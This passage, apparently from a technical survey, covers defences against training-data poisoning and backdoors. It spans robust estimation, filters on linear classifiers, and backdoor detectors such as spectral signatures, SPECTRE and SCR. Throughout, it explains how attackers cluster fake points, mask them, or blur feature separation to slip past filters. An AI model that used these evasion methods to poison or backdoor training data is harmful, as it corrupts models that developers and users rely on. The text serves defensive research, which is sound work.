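| Drug activity, 10% fakes (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam, 1% fakes (misclassified emails) | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

The other defences scored points by their distance from the centre, loss or gradient size. One used the same centred gradients as Sever but measured their total length instead of their position along one direction. In the regression tests, most of these defences did worse than removing nothing once there were enough fakes, because they mostly removed honest points and so increased the fakes' share of the remaining data.

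With 3 percent fakes in the spam data, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5 percent. The error stayed below about 7 percent in 42 of 48 attacks, and the other six succeeded through a kind of masking. In those six, the first model classified some of the fakes correctly, which gave them a gradient of zero, so their scores did not mark them as outliers. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other fakes and retrained. A third round of removal reduced the error in all six to 7.4 percent or less.

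These results are encouraging, but the spam attack came from research on other defences, and choosing the settings that hurt Sever most is a weaker test than designing a new attack against it. Both models were also linear. Researchers have since looked for the same spectral pattern in the internal features of neural networks, where the theory gives much less assurance.

*Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) corrects an error in the analysis of how much data Sever needs. It also shows that this analysis requires each example's loss to vary smoothly with the parameters. The paper's own algorithm needs smoothness only on average. At each training step, the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the gradient at the point nearest to the current parameters on a fine grid of parameter values. It needs on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithmic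 factors, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. The result covers only convex problems, which excludes most neural networks.

### What no estimator can avoid

Even with unlimited data and computing power, some error remains. Suppose the centres of two normal distributions are a distance of order ε apart, where ε is the fraction of fake points. An attacker can add fakes to one side of the first distribution and the opposite side of the second so that both contaminated datasets follow exactly the same distribution. No algorithm can tell which centre is correct. At 5 percent contamination, this works for centres 0.13 standard deviations apart, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.066 standard deviations in one of the two cases. The worst error of the one-dimensional median is also 0.066.

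For normal data with known covariance, the basic spectral filter comes within a factor of order √log(1/ε) of this limit. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a more elaborate filter that removes this factor if the attacker can only add points. If the attacker can also replace honest points, there is evidence that removing this factor would take an impractical amount of computation.

The limit is much worse when the defender knows only that the honest variance is at most 1 in every direction. Suppose 5 percent of the data lie 4.5 units from the rest. They could be fakes or a legitimate minority, because the variance stays just under 1 even when they are included. The true mean differs by √ε, or 0.22, between the two cases, and the defender cannot tell from the data which case is right.

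### Knowing what honest variance looks like

A variance of 476 is suspicious only if the defender expects about 1. Real data often vary far more in some directions than in others, and Diakonikolas and colleagues list this as the main weakness of Sever. If honest data already have a variance of 500 in some direction, an attacker can place the cluster in that direction. At r = 100, the cluster raises the variance only from 500 to 950, and each fake lies about 4.5 standard deviations of the honest data from the centre instead of 100.

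Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, give the most complete account so far of how much error increases when the honest covariance is unknown. They analyse four methods that adjust the weights of all the points in each round, using a single top eigenvector. The methods reach the best possible order of error when the honest covariance is known or is equal in all directions, and they need no information about how heavy the tails of the honest data are. For any other unknown covariance, the error bound includes an extra term of order √(εV), where V is the largest honest variance. With V at 500 and 5 percent fakes, that term is 5, as large as the shift in the original example. There is evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid this term without far more data.

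Their guarantees also require the share of weight the method may remove to be slightly more than ε and less than one third. Earlier work had shown that at one third or above, this kind of search can stop arbitrarily far from the best solution, and Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in their simulations.

The defender could estimate the honest covariance first, but for normal data a robust estimate takes on the order of d²/ε² points, compared with d/ε² for the mean. With 10,000 features and 5 percent fakes, that is 40 billion points instead of 4 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), which adapts the filter to learning from several related datasets when some are corrupted, similarly objects that the defender would have to solve a harder problem to solve an easier one.

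Other kinds of prior knowledge reduce the data needed. If the defender knows that only k features matter, they only need to check directions that involve k features at a time. Efficient methods then need on the order of k² log(d/k)/ε² points, or roughly 280,000 for k = 10 in the same example. Searching for these directions is slow, but *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) offers a faster way to do it within the filter. An attacker who knows which features the defender checks could use the others instead.

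### Honest groups that look like attacks

The filter cannot detect whether an outlier was planted. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* tests it on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In the clean data, the two directions of greatest variance give a plot that resembles a map of Europe. Adding fake data points ruined the plot. The filter largely restored it, but also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues consider it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers.

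That may be acceptable for drawing a map, but on training data the filter risks deleting a rare language, just as distance-based methods do. A defender can inspect what the filter removes, which is easier when the points share a direction than when they are scattered, but someone still has to decide whether the group is legitimate.

### When fakes are the majority

An attacker who controls only a small part of a dataset may still have written most of the examples on a narrow topic. If the honest share of those examples, α, is below one half, the attacker can create other groups that look exactly like the honest one but have different centres. With α at one quarter, there could be four equally convincing groups, and no algorithm could tell from the data alone which one is honest.

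List-decodable learning has a weaker requirement: the algorithm may return a short list of candidate centres instead of a single estimate, and at least one candidate must be close to the truth. For normal data with known covariance, earlier algorithms return on the order of 1/α candidates, with an error of order √log(1/α). The defender can then use a few trusted examples to pick from the list.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can make the error as small as the defender likes. For an error of η, the list needs about

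exp(C log²(1/α)/η²)

candidates, where C is a constant. This number doesn't depend on the number of features, and Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do with a substantially shorter list. The number of trusted examples needed to choose from it doesn't depend on the number of features either. If all the constants were 1, an honest share of one quarter and an error of 0.5 would require about 2,200 candidates and 31 trusted examples. Estimating the centre of 10,000 features to the same accuracy from trusted examples alone would take about 40,000 of them.

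The efficient version of the algorithm also needs an untrusted dataset whose size is at least d raised to a power proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. With the same constants, that is more than 10³⁰ points. For an error of 0.1, the list would have about 10⁸³ entries. For now, a defender with this many features would have to use the shorter list and accept its larger error.

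## Experiments on filtered training sets for simple classifiers

Developers who filter training data usually want an accurate classifier, but they can't work out its error rate from the error in an estimated centre. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates the most damage that any set of fake data points could do to a classifier after a given filter removes outliers.

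Their classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM of this kind gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. For an example with features x and label y (either +1 or −1), the training procedure tries to keep down the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y θ·x),

where θ is the list of weights. The loss is zero if the model gets the example right with a margin to spare. It is at least 1 if the model gets the example wrong, and it keeps growing as the mistake gets worse.

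### A limit on the damage from any attack

The defender trains only on points inside a region the filter allows. Steinhardt and colleagues combined two rules to define this region. One limits a point's distance from its class average, and the other, the slab rule, limits that distance along the line joining the two class averages. They set strict thresholds, at the 70th percentile of the clean data. At first they also let the defender use the true class averages, which no real defender would know.

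To get the limit, pick any model θ before the attack. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss on the clean data and fakes together, so the trained model's total can't be higher than θ's. And θ's loss on each fake can't be higher than its worst loss anywhere in the allowed region. If the number of fakes is ε times the number of clean examples, the trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

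(θ's average loss on the clean data) + ε × (θ's highest loss in the allowed region).

This limit holds for every θ, so the defender can look for the θ that makes it lowest. Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a worst loss of 0.2 in the allowed region. Fakes amounting to 30 percent of the clean data then can't push the average loss above 0.09. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the trained model gets at most 9 percent of the clean training examples wrong.

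The search for the best θ also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the allowed point that the current model fits worst, adds it to the fakes, and adjusts the model. For a fixed allowed region and a convex loss, the total loss under this attack approaches the upper limit as the number of steps grows, so the limit is not overly pessimistic.

The algorithm could put the fake examples anywhere in the allowed region, but on the images of handwritten digits it placed most of them close together around one point on the region's edge. This makes sense because, for any given model, some single point does the most damage. An attacker may therefore produce a cluster without trying to hide it.

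Steinhardt and colleagues ran the calculation on two image datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s, and Dogfish has 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. When the fakes equalled 30 percent of the clean data, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4 percent on either dataset, compared with calculated limits of 7 percent for MNIST-1-7 and 10 percent for Dogfish.

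The same filter did much worse on 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, where the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Adding only 3 percent fake data raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews have 89,527 features, one per word, and most words have little to do with whether the reviewer liked the film. These irrelevant features enlarge the region the filter allows without moving the two classes farther apart, so an attacker has plenty of room to place harmful points that the filter accepts.

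The limits are approximate because they assume that the model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and that the filter discards no clean examples that matter much. The calculation also needs the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters in advance but not to certify a dataset that may already contain fakes.

### When the fakes move the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class averages from the contaminated data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this made little difference for the two image datasets with fakes at 5 percent or less. At 30 percent, it raised the error from 1 to 40 percent on the digits and from 1 to 22 percent on Dogfish.

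The attack on the digits puts nearly all the fakes in one place, with one label. There are about 3,900 fakes, equal to 30 percent of the clean data, and each class has only about 6,500 clean images, so the fakes make up more than a third of the class they join. This shifts that class's average towards them. The line between the two class averages turns, and the slab turns with it, until the fakes can lie well beyond the other class's average and still pass. The limit on distance from the class average isn't tight enough by itself to stop them.

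This is another example of masking, with its effect measured in misclassified images. It also requires a very large attack. Few attackers could supply 3 fakes for every 10 honest examples, and the later experiments on the same datasets use a tenth of that proportion.

### Five filters and 3 percent fakes

In their 2018 experiments, Koh and colleagues allowed fakes equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data. The defender fits a filter to the contaminated data and discards the most suspicious 5 percent of each class, much milder than the 2017 thresholds. The five filters, all described earlier, are distance from the class average (L2), the slab, training loss, distance from a fitted subspace (SVD), and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour (k-NN).

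The attacker knows the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set, but must use the same poisoned points against all five filters. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and judged the attack by its result against the filter that limited the damage most.

Clustering defeats k-NN and tends to weaken the SVD and loss filters, for the reasons given in the first section. On the Enron emails, six identical fakes are enough to defeat k-NN, and the attacker has 124. The SVD filter keeps enough directions to account for 95 percent of the squared size of the data, and 124 copies add 124 times as much to that total as one copy. Fitting all 124 copies also reduces the training loss by 124 times as much as fitting one.

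The L2 filter is different because it uses the class average, which the fakes move only slightly. About 30 percent of the Enron emails, or roughly 1,240, are spam. If the attacker labels all 124 fakes as spam, they make up 9 percent of the class and move its average 9 percent of the way towards themselves. A remote cluster is then still 91 percent as far from the average as before. The slab filter uses the same averages and is about as stable at this level of contamination. To pass both filters, the attacker has to place the cluster within their limits.

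The 5 percent quota also limits how many fakes a filter can remove. One of the attacks divides its 124 fakes between the classes in inverse proportion to class size, which puts about 87 among the spam. Five percent of the enlarged spam class is 66 emails, so even a filter that ranked every fake above every genuine email would leave about 20 of the spam fakes in place.

### Why two locations are enough

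Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, both common linear classifiers, an attacker who clusters fake data points needs no more of them to steer the model than one who scatters them.

The theorem assumes that the allowed region is fixed and that each class's part of it is convex, so the straight line between any two allowed points in a class stays inside. If some set of fake points then makes the defender learn a particular model, a set no larger can do the same with points at only two locations, one per class. The number of copies at each location may have to be a fraction, which matters little when there are dozens.

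SVM training stops where the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. A fake that the model already fits with a margin to spare has no pull, so the attacker can drop it. Each remaining fake pulls by y·x, its list of features with a plus or minus sign, and only the sum of these pulls affects the model. The attacker can therefore replace all the remaining fakes of one class with the same number of copies of their average, which leaves the sum unchanged. The average is an allowed point because the allowed region is convex, and it has no margin to spare either because the model's score is linear.

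Three fake spam messages that use two particular words (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) times would produce exactly the same classifier as three messages that each use both words twice.

With logistic regression, how strongly a fake pulls on the model also depends on how badly the model fits it, so the attacker needs a weighted average. The proof shows that this never takes more copies than there were fakes in the original attack. An attack on an SVM with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) locations, or 90 for the ten digits.

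Averaging helps with the L2 filter as well, because the average of several points is never farther from a centre than the farthest of them. The theorem assumes that the filter's allowed region is fixed, but a real filter's region changes when the fakes move. Koh and colleagues argue that this change will tend to favour the clustered fakes, but they don't prove it.

### Finding the locations

The attacker still has to decide where to put the two clusters. Retraining the model and checking its test error for each candidate location would take far too long with thousands of features, so Koh and colleagues developed three shortcuts.

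The influence attack uses a formula for how the trained weights would change if a fake moved slightly. It repeatedly moves each fake in the direction that raises the test loss, then returns it to the nearest allowed point. The KKT attack (named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) starts from a bad set of weights, the "decoy", obtained by training a model on the clean data plus some test examples with their labels flipped. It then looks for two locations where the fakes' pull on the weights would cancel the clean data's pull at exactly the decoy weights. The min-max attack is the 2017 algorithm with the added condition that the decoy model must fit the fakes well. If training ends up near the decoy, the fakes then have low loss, so the loss filter does not single them out.

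The KKT attack, which works backwards, is much faster than the influence attack. It took 27 seconds to reach 17 percent error on the Enron emails, while the influence attack took 286 minutes, even with a graphics processor.

An email can't contain a word 0.3 times, so the attacks first compute fractional word counts and then round them at random, with 0.3 becoming 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. This keeps the average right but scatters the fakes, and with thousands of words the rounded copies can land far apart. Rounding also pushes the fakes outwards, because the square of 0.3 is 0.09, while the square of the rounded value averages 0.3. A fake that was just inside the L2 limit may therefore end up outside it. Koh and colleagues dealt with the scattering by using each rounded email two or three times. To deal with the outward push, they made the attack calculate the distance that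 a fake would have after rounding. That constraint also tended to produce word counts that were nearly whole before rounding.

### How much the error rose

The table shows the test error with 3 percent fake data, using the filter that limited the damage most. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

| Dataset | Without fakes | Influence attack | KKT attack | Min-max attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
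| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged | – | – |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | – | – |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | – | – | 13.7% |

The influence attack does somewhat better on Enron if it refits the filter as it goes. Koh and colleagues report 21 percent for this version in one place and 23 percent in another. With either figure, the three attacks reach similar results by quite different methods, so the damage is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one method.

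The L2 filter was essential, because without a limit on distance an attacker can change the model as much as they like. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points. The loss filter did the same on the Enron emails, mainly because rounding sometimes produced a poisoned example that the model fitted badly. The attacks would have been just as effective without the k-NN and SVD filters.

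Koh and colleagues also ran a basic influence attack that optimises each fake separately and so leaves them scattered. The fakes stayed within the L2 and slab limits, but the loss and SVD filters caught many of them, so the attack never raised the error on Enron above about 10 percent. This is the most direct evidence that clustering itself matters, and it shows that the SVD filter works against fakes that don't support one another. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the basic attack also lacked the correction for rounding, which accounts for a few points of the difference, and, according to the 2018 description, a smoothed version of the loss that makes the optimisation easier.

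Koh and colleagues argue that deleting repeated emails wouldn't stop the attack, because the attacker can add a little noise to the copies, and random rounding already has a similar effect. Their argument doesn't cover a defender who looks for emails that are too similar without being identical.

The resistance of the two image datasets fits the 2017 limits, but only the limits justify much confidence. When Koh and colleagues raised the share of fakes to 30 percent on MNIST-1-7, their influence attack added 1.1 percentage points to the error, or 7.5 points if it refitted the filter during the attack. The specialised 2017 attack had added 39 points with the same share of fakes. A defender who had tested only the weakest attack would have greatly overestimated the filter's protection.

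Some of the damage comes from the training loss rather than the filter. If the defender could find the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the contaminated data, fakes amounting to 3 percent of the clean data could add at most 3 percentage points to the error on the clean training examples. This is because the best model for the clean data would, at worst, misclassify every fake, and the defender's model can't make more mistakes in total than that one. The hinge loss has no such limit. A single misclassified fake can add as much loss as many ordinary mistakes, so training can favour a model that misclassifies honest emails to reduce the loss on that fake. People train with the hinge loss because finding the model with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard in general.

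Koh and colleagues doubt that a better outlier detector would solve the problem. Even a perfect model of clean data can't stop an attacker from adding too many plausible points from the same side. They are more hopeful about robust estimation, the approach behind Sever.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who has the defender's training data, test set and code is an extreme case, but a reasonable one for testing a defence, because a filter that relies on a secret design may fail once someone learns it. The error rates in the table, which assume such an attacker, are a poor forecast of what an ordinary spammer could achieve.

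In later experiments, the same researchers withheld the test emails and let the attacker optimise against the training data instead. Error on Enron fell from 23.7 to 19 percent under the min-max attack, from about 22.6 to 16.5 percent under the KKT attack, and from 18.3 to 10.9 percent under the influence attack. Knowing the exact test set clearly helps the attacker, but the two stronger attacks remain effective without it.

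Koh and colleagues also changed the defender's training without telling the attacker. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, mostly made the attacks more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any one example. A heavily regularised model can't fit both the fakes and the honest emails, so it fits the honest emails less well. With a tenth of the regularisation that the attacker expected, the error from the influence attack fell below 10 percent against the L2 filter, while the min-max attack still caused 22 percent.

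The loss filter benefited more than the other filters when the attacker did not know how the defender would train the model. It substantially reduced the damage when the defender trained with logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or went through the data only once instead of training to completion. The filter's scores depend on the model the defender learns, and an attacker who guesses that model wrongly may place fake points that the model fits badly. A defender could therefore keep the training details private, though the attacker can respond by leaving a wider safety margin.

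The restriction to linear models is more serious. The theorem and the 2017 limits both rely on training that finds the single best set of weights. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, depending partly on the random numbers used at the start. Koh and colleagues note that an attack could work with one random seed and fail with another. It could also push training towards an unusually bad set of weights, which no linear experiment would reveal. So these results show that the five filters can fail badly on realistic data, but not how often they fail for the models that most developers now train.

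The fakes were also conspicuous in ways the experiment didn't measure. They were lists of word counts, which needn't correspond to any sentence a person would write, so someone reading the emails might well have spotted them. And people will soon notice a spam filter that gets a quarter of its emails wrong.

### Filters that treat closeness as suspicious

If poisoned points get past a filter by being close together, the defender can look for points that are too close. Beta Poisoning is an easy first test of this idea. It is an untargeted attack that works mainly on linear models and requires no retraining. The attacker takes a weighted sum of some examples from one class, tunes the weights until the sum lands where that class is densest, and adds the result to the training set under the other class's label. After enough repetitions, no straight boundary can separate the two labels.

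Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, observed that the fake points lie very close to one another and near the average of the class they imitate. A filter that ignored the labels would rank them among the most typical points in the dataset. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed four defences around these two observations and tested them on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

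One of the four defences reverses the k-NN filter. It computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours, by default a tenth of the whole dataset, and flags the point if that average is too small. On both datasets, it flagged every fake and no genuine images, as did a rule that uses distances from the class averages. A third defence, based on clustering, was perfect on MNIST and nearly perfect on CIFAR-10.

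The idealised data with 10,000 features from the previous section help explain why the first rule can work so well. Honest points there lie about 100 units from the centre and about 141 from one another. Fakes placed at the centre would be about 100 units from every honest point and almost on top of each other. If fakes made up 5 percent of the data, a fake's average distance to the nearest tenth of the data would be about 50, compared with about 120 for an honest point. With many features, hardly any honest example is close to average in every respect, so Beta Poisoning puts its fakes in a nearly empty region.

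The fourth defence finds the majority label among a point's nearest neighbours and among twice as many neighbours, and flags the point if the two labels differ. The idea is that a fake has other fakes right beside it and honest examples of the opposite class a little farther out. This rule did worse than the others because it flagged too many honest images. It also depends heavily on the number of fakes. With neighbourhoods of 10 and 20 percent of the data, a fake in the middle of the opposite class gets flagged only if fakes outnumber honest points in the smaller neighbourhood but not in the larger one, which means they must make up between 5 and 10 percent of the data. An attacker whose fakes made up 3 percent would escape unless the defender chose smaller neighbourhoods.

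Perfect scores against Beta Poisoning are weak evidence that these rules would stop other attacks. Gulciftci and Gursoy built them to fit the fakes that Beta Poisoning produces, and a cluster in a different place can defeat them. If the 124 fakes in the Enron data all sat at one remote point, about 70 percent of a fake's 426 nearest neighbours (a tenth of the contaminated dataset) would be honest emails far away. The fake's average distance to its neighbours would look normal if those emails were about 1.4 times as far from the cluster as honest emails typically are from their own neighbours. Using only the five nearest neighbours would expose the cluster, but it would also flag any newsletter that arrived six times.

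General-purpose clustering has a similar ambiguity. DBSCAN, a widely used algorithm from the 1990s, counts how many points lie within a chosen radius of each point. Points with enough neighbours form clusters with them, and the algorithm labels the rest as noise. With a radius of 0.6 and a minimum of three points, DBSCAN finds two clusters and no noise among the nine honest values from −2 to 2 and the three fakes at 6, 6.1 and 6.2. Deleting the noise, which is the usual way to use DBSCAN against outliers, therefore leaves all three fakes in the data. Keeping only the largest cluster removes them, along with any small honest group.

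Even that defender is vulnerable to an attacker who knows the radius, because six more fakes, evenly spaced between 2 and 6, would link the two clusters into one. Six is a lot compared with nine honest values, but in a large dataset such a chain might take only a small fraction of the fakes the attacker can add.

Combining a limit on closeness with a limit on distance from the centre is more promising. The averaging argument for SVMs also works in reverse: an attacker can spread out a cluster without changing the model, as long as the average stays the same and every fake remains inside the allowed region and keeps its full effect on the model. Spreading the fakes until their spacing looks normal would therefore get them past a closeness check, but it leaves less room to shift them within the distance limit. In the 10,000-feature example, an L2 filter that discards the outermost 5 percent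 of honest points has a cutoff of about 101 units, and a tight cluster can sit at that distance. Fakes with as much natural variation as honest points are already about 100 units from the centre before the attacker shifts them. Once the shift reaches about 15 units, the filter catches half of them.

Together, the two checks would cut the attacker's reach from about 101 units to about 15. At 3 percent contamination, the remaining shift would still raise the variance in that direction from 1 to nearly 8, which a spectral filter could detect. Real emails are much less regular. Honest messages range from one line to many pages, and some are nearly identical, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

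## Experiments on backdoors in deep networks

Whether poisoned images form a cluster depends on what the defender compares. Suppose an attacker adds a small sticky note to photographs of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The photographs differ in angle, lighting and background, and the note covers only a few pixels, so the raw images needn't be close to one another.

A neural network turns each image into lists of numbers, layer by layer. These features, also called activations, increasingly reflect whatever helps predict the label. In the example, the note predicts the label "speed limit" perfectly, so training strengthens the network's response to it. Images that share little except the note can then end up close together in the last layers. Several defences therefore train a network on the suspect data, even though it may learn the backdoor, and look for a cluster in its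 features rather than isolated points.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on the stop-sign attack and others in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Their defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each label, the defender compresses the activations to ten dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, which places two centres and assigns every point to the nearer one.

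The algorithm also splits clean classes in two, so the defender must still decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one group and use it to classify that group. The retrained network mostly gives clean images their own label, but it classifies a stop sign with a note on it as a stop sign rather than giving it the attacker's label. Group size is also a clue, and checking it takes less computation. Clean classes never split more unevenly than about 70 to 30 in these tests.

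On handwritten digits with 10 percent of each class fake, the method had an F1 score of 99.96 percent. F1 combines the share of fakes found with the share of flagged images that are fake. The same clustering on raw pixels scored 15.8 percent. The method made no mistakes on the traffic signs or on a set of film reviews, but these were large attacks. With fakes at 10 percent or less of the target class, Chen and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor.

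Once the defender has found a group, a person can inspect it. In the film reviews, a list of the fake group's main topics included the trigger, an invented signature. The defender can then delete the fakes or give them their correct labels and continue training. For the digits, continued training took 14 passes through the corrected examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

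### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, applied one round of the spectral filter to network features, scoring each example within its class by its squared position along the direction of greatest variance. If the attacker could have added up to 250 fakes, the defender deletes the 375 highest scorers from every class, because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, and then retrains. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 images, this would delete 3,750 images to remove at most 250 fakes.

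The attacks put 250 or 500 fake images in one class, each with a small trigger, sometimes a single coloured pixel. One round of deletion usually left few or none of the fakes, and never more than 57. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within 2 percentage points of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it directly to the pixels. Measuring only the length of each feature vector also worked poorly, because the lengths for fake and honest images overlapped too much.

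Their theorem guarantees detection if the averages of the fake and honest features are at least

σ√(6/ε)

apart, where ε is the fake share of the class and σ² is a limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 500 fakes among 5,500 images, the required distance is about 8σ. With 125 fakes among 5,125, it is nearly 16σ. The constant 6 is not the best possible, but the formula shows why small attacks are harder to detect. It also shows why a single direction of large honest variance can be a problem, since that direction sets σ even if the fakes differ from honest images in another one.

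### SPECTRE

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found this problem in many of the attacks they tested in *SPECTRE*. The poisoned images differed from clean images along a direction in which clean images varied little, but the filter examined a direction in which clean images varied a lot.

SPECTRE first rescales the features so that the honest data have about the same variance in every direction. This is the idea behind the Mahalanobis distance, but SPECTRE estimates the honest covariance robustly, so that a poisoned cluster can't escape detection by inflating the estimate. Robust estimation needs far more than 5,000 images for 4,096 features, so the defender reduces the features to at most about 100 dimensions before rescaling them.

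After rescaling, the defender could score each example by its overall length or by its position along the top direction. SPECTRE uses a compromise, in which a direction with variance λ gets a weight proportional to

exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)),

where λ₁ is the largest variance. Setting α to zero treats all directions alike, and a very large α uses only the top one. Hayase and colleagues chose 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with normal variance.

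The next table shows how often the backdoor worked in their tests on CIFAR-10. In the three-pixel attack, each fake carried one of three pixels, which spread the fakes over several directions.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 fakes | 94% | 82% | 0.4% | 0% |
| One pixel, 250 fakes | 89% | 90% | 88% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 fakes | 63% | 84% | 83% | 0% |
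| Three pixels, 250 fakes | 91% | 91% | 37% | 0% |

With 125 fakes, the spectral filter removed honest images and the backdoor became more effective. But deleting 187 honest images would have raised the fakes' share of the class only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the backdoor's increased effectiveness.

Against the one-pixel attack with 125 fakes, the method removed none without rescaling, 51 when rescaling with the ordinary covariance, and 124 when rescaling with the robust covariance.

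SPECTRE's near-perfect record did not carry over when another group tested it on a different network and different attacks. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, ran it on six poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, and it did worse than spectral signatures on all six. In one, with fakes making up 1.5 percent of the training data, the network correctly classified only 20 percent of images with the trigger, both with SPECTRE and with no defence. Spectral signatures raised this to 31 percent. SPECTRE also left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, while spectral signatures reduced it by about a percentage point, so SPECTRE may have been set to remove fewer examples.

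### Attacks that blur the separation

All three defences need the fakes to stay separate from honest images in the features, and there were early signs that the fakes might not. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images that included 100 fakes. It reports that the method found no fakes for most pairs of classes, even when the defender knew which class to inspect.

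Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, then designed attacks to remove the separation. They kept the correct labels on some images with the trigger, so the network had to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger. They also made the triggers in the training data weaker and more varied than the one the attacker used after training.

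The table gives the share of fakes that each defence removed from CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 fakes, or 0.3 percent of the data, not counting the correctly labelled images that the adaptive attacks added. SCAn, a related defence, assumes that images vary around their class average in the same way in every class.

| Defence | Six standard attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
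|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data and the defender retrained, the two adaptive backdoors still worked 69 and 95 percent of the time. Using fewer fakes would not have been enough by itself, since SPECTRE removed 84 percent of the fakes in a standard blended attack that used only 50. Both changes mattered, since SPECTRE removed 67 percent of the blended fakes when the attack left out the correctly labelled images, and 28 percent when it used a uniform trigger.

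This makes the attack less effective. The blended attack succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with no defence, down from 89 percent for the standard version, and adding more correctly labelled images weakened it further. With around 1,000 fakes, both attacks became much easier to detect, because the network learned a strong response to the trigger anyway. Qi and colleagues also found that a boundary fitted with knowledge of which images were fake could still partly separate them from the rest. Some of the information that distinguishes the fakes therefore remained, and a better detector might be able to use it.

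### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of the older defences have had mixed results. *CatBack* (2025), an attack on models trained on tables of data, got past spectral signatures in more than 75 percent of cases and was harder to detect when it used fewer fakes.

A very large attack can also succeed. Tamang (2026) found this in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, using a simple white square as the trigger. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The spectral column gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen honest image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

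| Fakes, share of all data | Fakes, share of target class | Found by activation clustering | Spectral signatures (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 92% | 0.93 |
| 5% | 33% | 96% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 |

Tamang flags the smaller of the two groups only if it holds at most 35 percent of the class. This rule prevents many false alarms, but the defence therefore flags nothing when half the class is fake. The spectral score also fails when the two groups are equally large, because their overall average lies halfway between them and squared distance from that average does not distinguish them. Part of the earlier decline comes from ranking the images within each class before pooling the ranks. With a third of the class fake, even a perfect detector would get only about 0.85.

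Few attackers could supply a tenth of a large dataset, but supplying half of one rare class may be much easier. Chen and colleagues' retraining check doesn't use a size limit, so it might do better against such an attack, though they tested it with at most 33 percent fakes.

The best recent results come from *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which assumes that the defender has 30 verified images per class. For each suspect image, the defender finds the weighted average of verified images from the same class that best matches its features, and subtracts that average from them. The remainder should be small or peculiar to the image if the image is honest, but similar across fakes with the same trigger. SCR looks for a shared direction among the remainders and flags the images that lie far along it.

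Across twelve attacks on three datasets, SCR detected more than 99.5 percent of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of honest images. The twelve included Qi and colleagues' blended attack, but Yang and colleagues kept only attacks that worked more than 80 percent of the time, and the original blended attack worked less often than that. The version they tested may have been stronger and easier to detect than the original.

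SCR also selects classes to inspect by comparing the size of each class's shift with the median. This works if the attacker has targeted one class, as SCR assumes. An attacker who targeted most classes could in principle cause masking again, among classes instead of images.

### Removing examples that are isolated during training

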